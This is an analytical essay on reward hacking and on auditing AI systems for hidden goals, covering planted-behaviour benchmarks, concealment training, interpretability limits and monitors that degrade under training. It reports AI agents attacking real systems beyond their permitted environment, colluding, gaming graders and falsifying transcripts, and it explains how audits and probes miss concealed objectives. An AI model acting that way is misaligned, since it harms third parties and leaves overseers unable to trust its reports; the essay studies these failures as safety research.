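D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the vectors from before reinforcement learning. A deviation counts for more in directions where the earlier answers varied little. If the earlier vectors are normally distributed, D² follows a known distribution, the chi-squared, so each answer gets a p-value. Answers with a p-value below 0.01 count as outliers, and the new index is the share of outliers. About 1% of ordinary answers would qualify by chance, which gives the developer a baseline. Hacked answers stood out in this way across four language models and 15 datasets.

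Both indices use the internal states of the reward model, which Beigi and colleagues contrast with PRIME, a method that studies the model being trained. A high value means only that the answers have become unlike the earlier ones. Unusually good answers could therefore raise an index, and it would miss hacks that resemble ordinary answers. It is still sensible to measure this for extremal failure, because a reward model has little basis for scoring answers unlike any it has seen.

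The 2025 paper also subtracts a multiple of the distance D(s) from the reward during training. GPT-4 compared the resulting 7-billion-parameter model with one trained without the penalty. On harmlessness prompts, it preferred the model trained with the penalty in 39.2% of comparisons and the other in 16.3%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 28.2% and 24.2%. A developer who trains against the distance should trust it less as a warning sign, as with a probe.

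### When the model acts on the wrong feature

A goal estimate helps most with causal failure. Manheim and Garrabrant list three ways to break the link between goal and metric: intervening on a cause they share, on a step between them, or on the metric itself. A coding model that plants a configuration file to change how the tests run intervenes on the metric itself. A model that pads its answers to raise its reward model score intervenes on a step between the goal and the metric.

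*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts that causal failure will look much like regressional failure in its experiments, so a graph of proxy against true reward would not separate them. The remedies differ. Averaging more ratings reduces the noise behind regressional failure, but it does not correct a preference for length that every rater shares. A developer who knows that the model is pursuing length can instead compare answers of equal length. Obj-Disco's list for a reward model meant to promote helpfulness gave "longer responses" a large weight, which is the kind of evidence that would prompt this comparison.

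Goal misgeneralization gives a similar reason to study goals. Better measurement would not have helped the CoinRun agent, because its reward was already accurate. Moving a few of the coins during training did help, but someone first had to suspect that the agent was pursuing something other than the coins.

A proxy can also fail because of the developers' own interventions. Suppose a company adopts the coding model and its engineers stop reviewing any program that passes the tests. Passing used to mean that a program had also satisfied a reviewer. It is now weaker evidence that the program is good, even though the model's goal has not changed.

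### Cheaper remedies

Even where a goal estimate would help, developers have simpler options. The simplest is a held-out check, which measures the intended goal separately from the proxy that the developers optimize. If a second test suite's errors are independent of the first's, the program that scored 4 on the first suite will score 2 on average on the second, and anyone who runs the tests can see the shortfall.

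The developer can't use the second suite for selection and still have an independent check on the chosen programs. Picking programs by their average score on both suites halves the noise variance and so selects better programs. A winner with an average of 4 then has an expected true value of 4 × 1/(1 + ½), or about 2.7.

Better measurement also reduces extremal failure. In the scaling-law experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and beyond that point more data improved all of them. Fresh data collected during training should help too. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed R(d) = d(α − β log d). If the developers retrain the reward model on new feedback k times, each round covers a distance of d/k, and the total is

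k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain is βd log k. The α term does not change, so new feedback reduces extremal failure but not regressional failure. This is only a prediction, because it assumes that the coefficients stay constant from round to round and that the distances add up.

Developers can also stop optimizing earlier. In the PRIME experiment, the pass rate on the complete tests peaked well before the end of training and then collapsed, so a periodic check against held-out tests would have shown the developers when to stop. They would have kept a model with about four times the final pass rate, though it would still have failed half the tests. Penalizing the model for moving away from its original behaviour may achieve little more than stopping early. In the scaling-law experiments, such a penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early,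 though the researchers warn that the result may depend on their training settings. In the *InfoRM* experiments, a small penalty made training more stable, but a larger one noticeably reduced final quality.

### Comparing models by their outputs

Developers can compare a model before and after training to see what training changed, an approach called model diffing. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a sparse autoencoder does this better than a language model that reads the answers. The study collected pairs of models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real conversations. In the simple method, a language model notes how each pair of answers differs, and the system groups similar notes and summarizes each group as a claim such as "Model A gives shorter answers". In the other method, a separate "reader" model with a sparse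 autoencoder processes the answers, and the features whose activity differs most between the two models' answers become the claims.

The researchers tested the claims on 500 new prompts, measuring how often a claimed difference appeared and, when it did, how often the claim named the right model. The two methods performed about equally well on both measures, but the simple method's claims were in a more useful form. When comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simple method found that the newer one used more tables, while the autoencoder method identified the pipe and hyphen characters that tables are made of. Both methods found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, but only the simple method detected that its answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

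This is weaker evidence against internal methods than it seems, because both methods, including the autoencoder, worked only from the outputs of the two models under comparison. Both missed a model's trained assumption that its user was female, which rarely showed in its answers. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. This limitation matters less for statistical failure. A model that has drifted towards padding or special-casing has no reason to hide the change, so a careful reader of its outputs can often find it.

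### When nobody can measure the goal

The best reply to all this is that the cheaper remedies assume a trustworthy measure of the intended goal, which is often what the developers lack. A held-out check reveals only errors that it does not share with the proxy. Let B be an error common to both:

U = V + B + N and U′ = V + B + N′.

If all the components are independent with equal variance, an answer that scores 6 on the proxy has an average true value of 6 × 1/3 = 2 and an average score of 6 × 2/3 = 4 on the held-out check. The developer sees a shortfall of 2, but the real shortfall is 4. Adding more checks with the same blind spot would not reveal the other 2.

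Such shared errors are common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges that its "true" reward was another model's score and that human labels may also miss what people want. It cites a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, and that a reward based on an AI judge inherits the judge's biases. A second judge of the same kind would probably miss the same fabrications.

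Studying the model itself provides evidence that does not come from scoring its answers. If an auditor found that the robotic hand was positioning itself relative to the camera, that would expose the error even though every human rater had approved. The auditor would still need some idea of the intended goal to recognise this target as wrong, but it is easier to see that "looks like grasping" is the wrong target than to catch each deception.

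How much a goal estimate helps with statistical failure therefore depends on the task. Studying the model's goal adds little for short programs with a clear specification, because developers can write more tests. For medical advice or a long research project, where nobody can score the result reliably, a goal estimate could provide evidence that no held-out check does. But that evidence has to be independent of the evaluator. Obj-Disco and PRIME both rely on language models as judges, so if those judges miss the same errors as the reward, the goal estimate could miss them too.

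## Finding objectives that behaviour conceals

A coding model that hides what it pursues is harder to study than one that drifts towards padding its answers or writing special cases for its tests. The fourth premise is that a goal estimate would reveal the aim even if the model hides it. Nobody can check this on a model whose aims are unknown, so researchers train a known flaw into a model, train the model not to admit it, and see whether an auditor can find it. They call such a model a model organism.

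### 56 models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models by training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version agrees with users even when they are wrong. Another favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally. The version closest to the coding model writes the expected test results into its program when a problem is impossible, then presents the program as a complete solution.

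The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript-trained models learned from 6,000 conversations, and the assistant showed the behaviour in half of them. Document-trained models learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when questioned. In a post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. To lower these rates, they ran an automated attacker that tried to extract confessions, kept the attempts that worked, and had a language model rewrite the replies without the admission. They then trained some models to imitate the rewritten replies and others with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write.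 After KTO, the confession rates were about 2% and 1% respectively. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of teaching concealment gave 56 models.

The auditor was a language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could hold long conversations with the model under study and set its system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation). After writing 25,000 tokens, the auditor had to name ten candidate behaviours, and a separate model checked whether any of them matched the planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 configurations, one with chat alone and 12 that each added one tool. They ran each configuration 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

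This scoring is generous, since nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. The auditor also knew that there was a planted behaviour to find. Someone auditing a new coding model has neither advantage.

### Which tools helped

Some of the added tools were purely behavioural. The auditor could prefill the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message (user sampling), or have it continue raw text with no chat format (text completion). Each of these three also came in a "scaffolded" version, in which another language model wrote a varied batch of prompts, ran them all, and gave the auditor every prompt with its result. The auditor could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated system that probes models in long conversations.

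The five internal tools were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. One kind added a direction computed from pairs of honest and dishonest replies, and the other added one computed from openings that tend to draw out a confession.

The table shows how often the auditor found the planted behaviour, averaged over all 56 models.

| Added to plain chat | Successful runs (%) |
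|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0 |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 |

The three best tools were all behavioural, and they helped only when another model varied the prompts. Plain chat worked well for behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion.

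The benefit of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On the easiest class, document-trained models that had learned concealment by imitation, the auditor's success rate rose from 40.2% with plain chat to an average of 46.9% with the five internal tools. Honesty steering scored 11 points below plain chat on these models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. On transcript-trained models with the same concealment training, the internal tools made almost no difference (34.4% against 33.5%). On models that had learned concealment through KTO, they lowered the auditor's success rate by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 for transcript-trained ones.

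The behavioural tools also did poorly on the hardest models, those trained on transcripts and with KTO. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points on these models, and nine of the 12 did worse. Scaffolded text completion did much better on document-trained models, finding the behaviour in 86.6% of runs when the models had learned concealment by imitation and 82.6% when they had learned it through KTO. That makes sense, because a model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 will readily write another one. A coding model that picked up its aim from its reward would not have been trained on documents describing that aim, so the 58% average probably overstates how often text completion would find it.

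These results cast some doubt on the fourth premise, since the internal tools stopped helping where the concealment training was most thorough. AuditBench did not test relevance patching or any other gradient method, though relevance patching still helped a little in Pando when models gave misleading explanations. The Pando auditor also had an easier task, because it knew that the rule used some of ten listed fields, while the AuditBench auditor had to think of the behaviour itself.

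### Evidence that the auditor could not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the auditor, using a judge model to decide whether the tool's output contained information that would identify the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the auditor, a mismatch they call the tool-to-agent gap.

In one case study, the model has an anti-regulation behaviour: it expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. In the easiest class, the auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder helped as intended. Its active features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments, which led the auditor to question the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. The auditor succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles,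 and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion, neither of which needs access to activations.

The internal evidence identified a topic, and the auditor then had to ask the model about its attitude to that topic. This is a reasonable way to divide the work. The counts may overstate how well the tools work, because this model was one of 12 that the researchers had used while developing them.

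One cause of the gap is that auditors neglected some of their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without scaffolding, the auditor never used it. When auditors used prefilling, they often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose.

Other tools misled the auditor. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor spent its effort on these. Replacing plain chat with Petri raised the auditor's success on the model that defers to users from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, but lowered it on the model with a strong concern for animal welfare from 60 to 37. Auditors that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to check ideas from the summaries.

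The hardest step was forming the right hypothesis. On the model that hard-codes test results, the sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and did not check whether the model was writing the answers into its programs. It also formed the wrong hypothesis from behavioural evidence, when Petri's summaries directly described one model's enthusiasm rising over a conversation and the auditor took this for sycophancy.

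Some behaviours appear only with a trigger that the auditor is unlikely to guess. One model praised only Anthropic's researchers, and none of the internal tools helped the auditor discover this. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle all used activations from 50 generic prompts, which probably never triggered the behaviour. Scaffolded user sampling, which has the model write the user's side of a conversation, found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version. Both versions had learned concealment by imitation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then tried that identity.

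A stronger auditor might close part of the gap, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. They also report that three of four human teams found a hidden reward-hacking objective in a blind auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. In another 2025 game, Taylor and colleagues asked auditors to identify models that were sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming on capability tests. The auditors could not tell which models were sandbagging from inputs and outputs alone. This supports the premise's claim that behaviour can conceal an aim, but it doesn't show that internal evidence reveals one.

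### Whether planted behaviours resemble real ones

All of this matters only if finding a planted behaviour is like finding an aim that arose by itself. Most of the behaviours in AuditBench are dispositions, such as flattering the user, not learned goals. The models also learned not to mention a behaviour they kept displaying, which is different from choosing to conceal it.

Planting a behaviour may leave marks that make it easy to find. Minder and colleagues showed this in 2025 by comparing a model before and after narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on one kind of data. They ran both versions on text unrelated to that data and averaged the difference in activations,

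δ = (1/N) Σᵢ [h_after(xᵢ) − h_before(xᵢ)],

where xᵢ is the i-th of N texts. Adding a multiple of δ to the activations while the model wrote was often enough to bring the planted behaviour into view, even though the prompts had nothing to do with it. An agent that had these differences also inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. Part of what an auditor finds in such a model is therefore the residue of an unusual training set. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that their own models may be easier to audit for this reason. Minder and colleagues also found that mixing unrelated data into the training weakened the effect.

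Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method affects how easily tools find a planted quirk. They built 61 small models of about a billion parameters with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk by several methods and adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed it about equally often, so that differences in how easily a tool found the quirk would not simply reflect how often the model displayed it.

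Six of the methods added the quirk after the model's ordinary training had finished. The seventh tried to imitate how a flaw might arise in practice by rerunning one stage of ordinary training with altered data that carried the quirk. The researchers could do this with OLMo, one of their two base models, because its whole training history is public. The stage they reran was direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Models given the quirk by the seventh method ranked lowest or second lowest in nearly every comparison that used activation oracles or steering.

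The researchers then used the quirky models as teachers, training student models only on their ordinary-looking answers. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher. The students showed the quirks about as often as the original models did, but activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in the students, compared with 41.1% in the originals. For students of DPO-trained teachers, the figure was 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual fine-tuning data has an unnatural style, which leaves a signature in the original models that the students do not inherit.

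They also found no simple rule for making test models realistic. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the oracles much less accurate in two of eight comparisons, much more accurate in two, and made little difference in the other four. The training method that produced the most readable quirk varied with the quirk, the base model and the tool. Changing the order of the training data hardly mattered, so these differences were not just noise between runs.

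The strongest results also depended on having the original model for comparison. The developers of the coding model have checkpoints from before its reinforcement learning, but the difference between those and the final model contains everything the training taught it, including how to program.

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models and found that their chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the base model's. The naturalness of their written reasoning had fallen to 46.7%, on a scale where 100% means that a judge cannot tell it from the base model's. Retraining the models on the same rules with DPO repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat ability recovered most, so its poor results in Pando may be partly due to damaged models.

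That seems to conflict with the work on quirks, where the more realistic models were harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace also analysed 19 of those models, and found that the logit lens gave clearer evidence of the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. The two findings mostly concern different tools, and both studies found exceptions. In a third set of models, which the researchers had trained to make biased medical decisions, those that kept more of the base model's abilities showed clearer internal evidence of a racial bias but weaker evidence of a gender bias. These are correlations, so they don't show that repairing a model makes its secrets easier or harder to find.

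The AuditBench figures could therefore be too high or too low for a system whose aims came from its ordinary training. Szablewski and colleagues expect flaws that arise early in training to be harder to detect, because later training spreads the signal more widely. If so, the gain of about seven points in the easiest class is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

### What Anthropic's models were pursuing

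In 2026, investigators had to infer what far more capable systems were pursuing, with no planted objective to check their conclusions against. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations built by an outside partner. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

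Anthropic had described three of these incidents in July and concluded that the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. It based this on the models' reasoning, in which they repeatedly said so. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew the conclusion and acknowledged that it should not have relied on what a model said to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

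The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which took harmful actions against real systems while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. It may have mistakenly believed this and been trying to complete the exercise within proper limits, or it may have pursued the exercise with little regard for whether the harm was real. Both explanations fit its actions and much of its reasoning.

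To separate them, the investigators edited what the model had just seen at chosen points in the record and reran it from there. If the false belief explained the harm, evidence that the systems were real should have reduced it. At one of these points, such evidence raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. The model stopped using its original route altogether only when the investigators inserted a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

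Other experiments pointed to biased reasoning. The investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, and in 27% when the question came with an assurance that no operator would read the reply.

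The model's own earlier turns also affected its behaviour. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed the reminder.

Anthropic called the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, of coordination between agents, or of attempts to evade oversight. On this account, Mythos 5's goal was to carry out the exercise it had been given, and it discounted signs that doing so would cause harm.

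The other models need different estimates. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. It attacked much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped attacking as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, but it continued in most reruns, so the stop may have been luck.

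Internal evidence played a small part. The investigators used natural-language autoencoders and a tool that compares an activation with the average activation before a given word. For Mythos 5, these tools gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Anthropic warned that the autoencoders can produce false information, and gave weight to a concept only when both tools indicated it. Anthropic relied most on the written reasoning and the follow-up answers, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

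The withdrawn claim casts some doubt on that preference, because the claim came from reading the model's reasoning. The reruns, which are behavioural experiments on the model's inputs, did the most to correct it. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning for sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's insistence that nothing was real as true.

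The assessment has two weaknesses. Anthropic was judging its own models, and it relied heavily on language models to classify their outputs. It has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, independently investigate all four incidents. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, partly because it had never tested the models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits.

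### What OpenAI's agents were pursuing

OpenAI's agents come closer to adversarial proxy failure, because they tried to deceive the software that scored them. In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI described their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks and attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased research model.

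Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. About 1,200 agents exchanged them, although they should have been isolated from one another, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

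Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had been told to exploit flaws that nobody could exploit as specified. They looked for a general way to make the scorer accept an answer anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to make a false solution look genuine. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

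The agents' behaviour fits the definition of a learned goal better than most of the laboratory examples do, because they tried several ways to get a passing score: replacing the program they were supposed to attack, altering their own records, and interfering with the grading. The coding model's loopholes serve the same end on a much smaller scale. As with the models that Højmark and colleagues studied, the agents' actions depended on what they believed about the grader. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented the check on transcripts, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

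"Wants its own task to pass" is too simple an estimate of these agents' objective. Some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own task, in order to gain information for the others. Some of these believed they were bound to fail anyway, because they had already seen the answer by a forbidden route. Having little to lose would make their behaviour less surprising, but it doesn't explain why they chose to help.

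The estimate also covers a selected group of agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and METR studied those that used the message board. Most of them faced impossible tasks in an evaluation where they were told to hack, so their conduct is weak evidence about what the same models pursue when a task is possible.

METR could tell that the agents wanted to fool the scorer by reading their messages and reasoning, where they discussed their aims openly, so it did not need to examine their activations. But the agents also developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. The agents did this to fool an automated scorer, but investigators rely on the same transcripts.

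The investigation had other limits. The transcripts were so long that METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and its data left out a small fraction of the relevant activity. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. METR also admits it knew while drafting that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again, but it stands by its findings.

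## How far a clean result can be trusted

The fifth premise in the case for studying learned goals is that a goal estimate stays accurate when training, or the system itself, works against it. This matters most when an audit finds nothing. Developers can investigate an alarm, but they will probably release the model after a clean result, so they need to know how far to trust it.

### What an alarm and a clean result are worth

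Suppose that 1 system in 100 has a hidden objective, and that an audit catches 90% of these while raising a false alarm on 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 systems, 100 have a hidden objective, and the audit flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 that have none. A flagged system therefore has a 90 in 585 chance, or about 15%, of having a hidden objective. Of the 9,415 systems that pass, 10 have a hidden objective, so the chance after a clean result is about 0.1%.

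If concealment cuts the detection rate to 30%, the audit misses 70 of the 100 systems that hide an objective. Those 70 make up about 0.74% of the 9,475 systems that pass, which is not much lower than the 1% the developers would have assumed without an audit. The developers would also have trouble noticing the drop in detection, because the total number of alarms falls only from 585 to 525.

In general, if an audit detects a share s of hidden objectives and raises false alarms on a share f of other systems, then after a clean result

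odds of a hidden objective = previous odds × (1 − s)/(1 − f).

With f at 5%, the multiplier is 0.11 when s is 90% and 0.74 when s is 30%. The value of a clean result therefore depends almost entirely on s, which developers can measure only on systems whose objectives they already know. The best tool in AuditBench succeeded in 58% of runs, which would leave a risk of 0.44% if f were also 5%. AuditBench could not measure false alarms because all its models had a planted behaviour. To give developers 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of cases, an audit would have to succeed on 299 test models in a row, and that confidence would apply only to objectives that resemble the planted ones.

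### Why internal methods cannot prove absence

Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Writing in a personal capacity, he argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current lines of research will not produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems, whether or not the methods involve looking inside those systems.

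Nanda is arguing against a view he used to hold, that only internal evidence can show that a sufficiently capable system is honest. The reasoning is that a deceptive system could behave exactly as its examiners hope, but would find its internal computations much harder to fake. Nanda agrees that behavioural tests have this weakness, but he objects that people who press the point don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools make errors and miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to check them against. Networks also seem to contain many untidy rules and special cases alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that something as important as deception is in the cleaner part, but he can't say for sure.

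Finding a deceptive mechanism would be evidence that a system is deceptive, but failing to find one might mean only that the researchers missed it. Nobody knows whether they would have to understand 90% of a network or 99.99% of it before finding nothing was strong evidence that the system isn't deceptive, so the value of s in the worked example is unknown.

If researchers understood 99.9% of a network, they might get round this problem by discarding the rest and running only the parts they understood. That would remove any deceptive mechanism in the discarded part, even if no one had found it. Current tools fall far short of this, as the GPT-4 experiment with a 16-million-feature dictionary showed. Even a much better reconstruction could carry information that its labels don't describe, because a feature's exact strength can matter as well as whether it is active.

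Nanda still sees a role for internal methods. He calls interpretability "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy" that would make deception harder and riskier for a system. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system has a hidden objective. A behavioural audit catches 60% of hidden objectives and an internal one catches only 30%, each with 5% false alarms. A clean result from the behavioural audit lowers the risk to 0.42%. A clean result from the internal audit as well lowers it to 0.31%, so the weaker method removes about a quarter of the remaining risk. This assumes that the two audits fail independently, so that whatever hides an objective from one does not also hide it from the other.

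Internal evidence may have another advantage over a commercial chatbot's answers, because companies train those answers heavily to be friendly and reassuring but have done much less to shape what a probe detects in the activations. This advantage lasts only while developers leave the activations out of training.

### Neurons with one main meaning

Nanda's doubts rest partly on how little of a network researchers can read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can read far more than they thought. The essay is about neurons, a network's individual processing units. Researchers had long observed that a single neuron responds to things that seem unrelated. Many explained this by superposition, the idea that a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons because those concepts rarely occur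 together.

Cammarata, who helped to propose that explanation, now thinks it was a misreading of the evidence. His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. It also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a snail's shell. He argues that most of the remaining cases arise when a neuron's first meaning expands to related ones. One language neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then picked up "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

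According to the blogger thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata's team audited Qwen3-32B, a large open model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as two "poles". They estimate that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, that 7% have two related functions, and that 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The Hindustan Times reports that in 2023 Cammarata interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

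The rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, as thezvi points out. The models, the tools and the standards for counting a neuron as understood all differ. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's standard defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary, and he has promised a technical paper.

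If the hypothesis is right, it could still change what a clean result means. Cammarata argues that understanding compounds, because each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing. Mapping the whole network might then be easier than tracing one vague concept, such as deception, through many unexplained parts. With a complete map, an auditor could argue that a mechanism is absent because everything present has another explanation, which would answer Nanda's problem. Others in the field have been much less hopeful. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which welcomes the essay, also quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic on the possibility that much of a network is "effectively unobservable dark matter".

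Nanda doubts that explaining the neurons would give a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Even if 70% of its neurons had a single main meaning, some 92,000 would not. The coding model has a similar problem on a smaller scale. One neuron might respond to configuration files and another to software that runs tests. Both labels could be correct, but both neurons would fire whether the model was setting up a project properly or tampering with the tests. The sparse autoencoders in Pando had the same problem.

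### When the estimate becomes a target

If developers start to train on the goal estimate, which so far they have only observed, it becomes a proxy like any other. Training then reinforces changes that affect only the measurement as readily as real changes in what the model pursues. For example, the PRIME score of Beigi and colleagues would be a much poorer warning sign if developers trained models to lower it.

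In the worked example, an audit with 90% detection flags 585 of the 10,000 systems, 90 of which have hidden objectives. If the developers discard every flagged system, 0.1% of those they keep hide an objective. Suppose they instead retrain the flagged systems until each one passes, and the training removes the objective from 45 of the 90 but removes only its visible signs from the other 45. All 10,000 systems now pass, but 55 of them, or 0.55%, hide an objective, because the audit also missed 10 at the start. The developers have kept 585 more systems, but the share that hide an objective is five times as high, and running the audit again would not help find them because every system passes it.

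Training pressure can also teach a model to defeat a monitor. How often this happens and how much harm it does depend on how developers use the monitor.

### A monitor that worked and a probe that drifted

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole. The model earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3.0 for passing the tests, but it could also pass by overwriting the function that ran them. Without a monitor, it learned to do this in all ten training runs. The researchers then added penalties from either a probe or a larger language model that judged the written answers. Most runs still ended in hacking when each monitor's threshold was set to give about 5% false alarms.

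A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would do. For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors that knew the right answer but made random mistakes. A hack that passes earns 3.5 points. If a monitor catches 90% of hacks and the penalty is 3.0 points, the average hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.55, minus 0.3 for false alarms on 10% of attempts. That leaves 1.25, which is more than the average hack earns. By the same arithmetic, hacking earns more when the monitor catches fewer than 75% of hacks.

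The simulated monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as real ones of similar or higher initial accuracy, because their mistakes were random and left no pattern for training to reinforce, whereas real monitors make systematic mistakes. In another task, where the model could earn points by inventing facts in short biographies, a probe caught 68% of the inventions in the probe's training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to hack. The drop may be partly because the probe was trained on different material, but a developer who relied on the 68% figure would still have trusted the monitor too much.

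The researchers also built a probe from examples of the hack they wanted to stop, taken from three earlier runs. To see whether training disturbed the probe, they measured representation drift, which is the probe's score on the trained model's activations minus its score on the original model's activations, with scores ranging from 0 to 1. When they repeated the three runs with the probe as a monitor, hacking never became established and the drift was 0.00. In runs with new orderings of the training data, the probe suppressed hacking again, but the drift was −0.32 (95% confidence interval −0.36 to −0.27). A probe built from unrelated data, which had failed to stop hacking, had a drift of −0.24.

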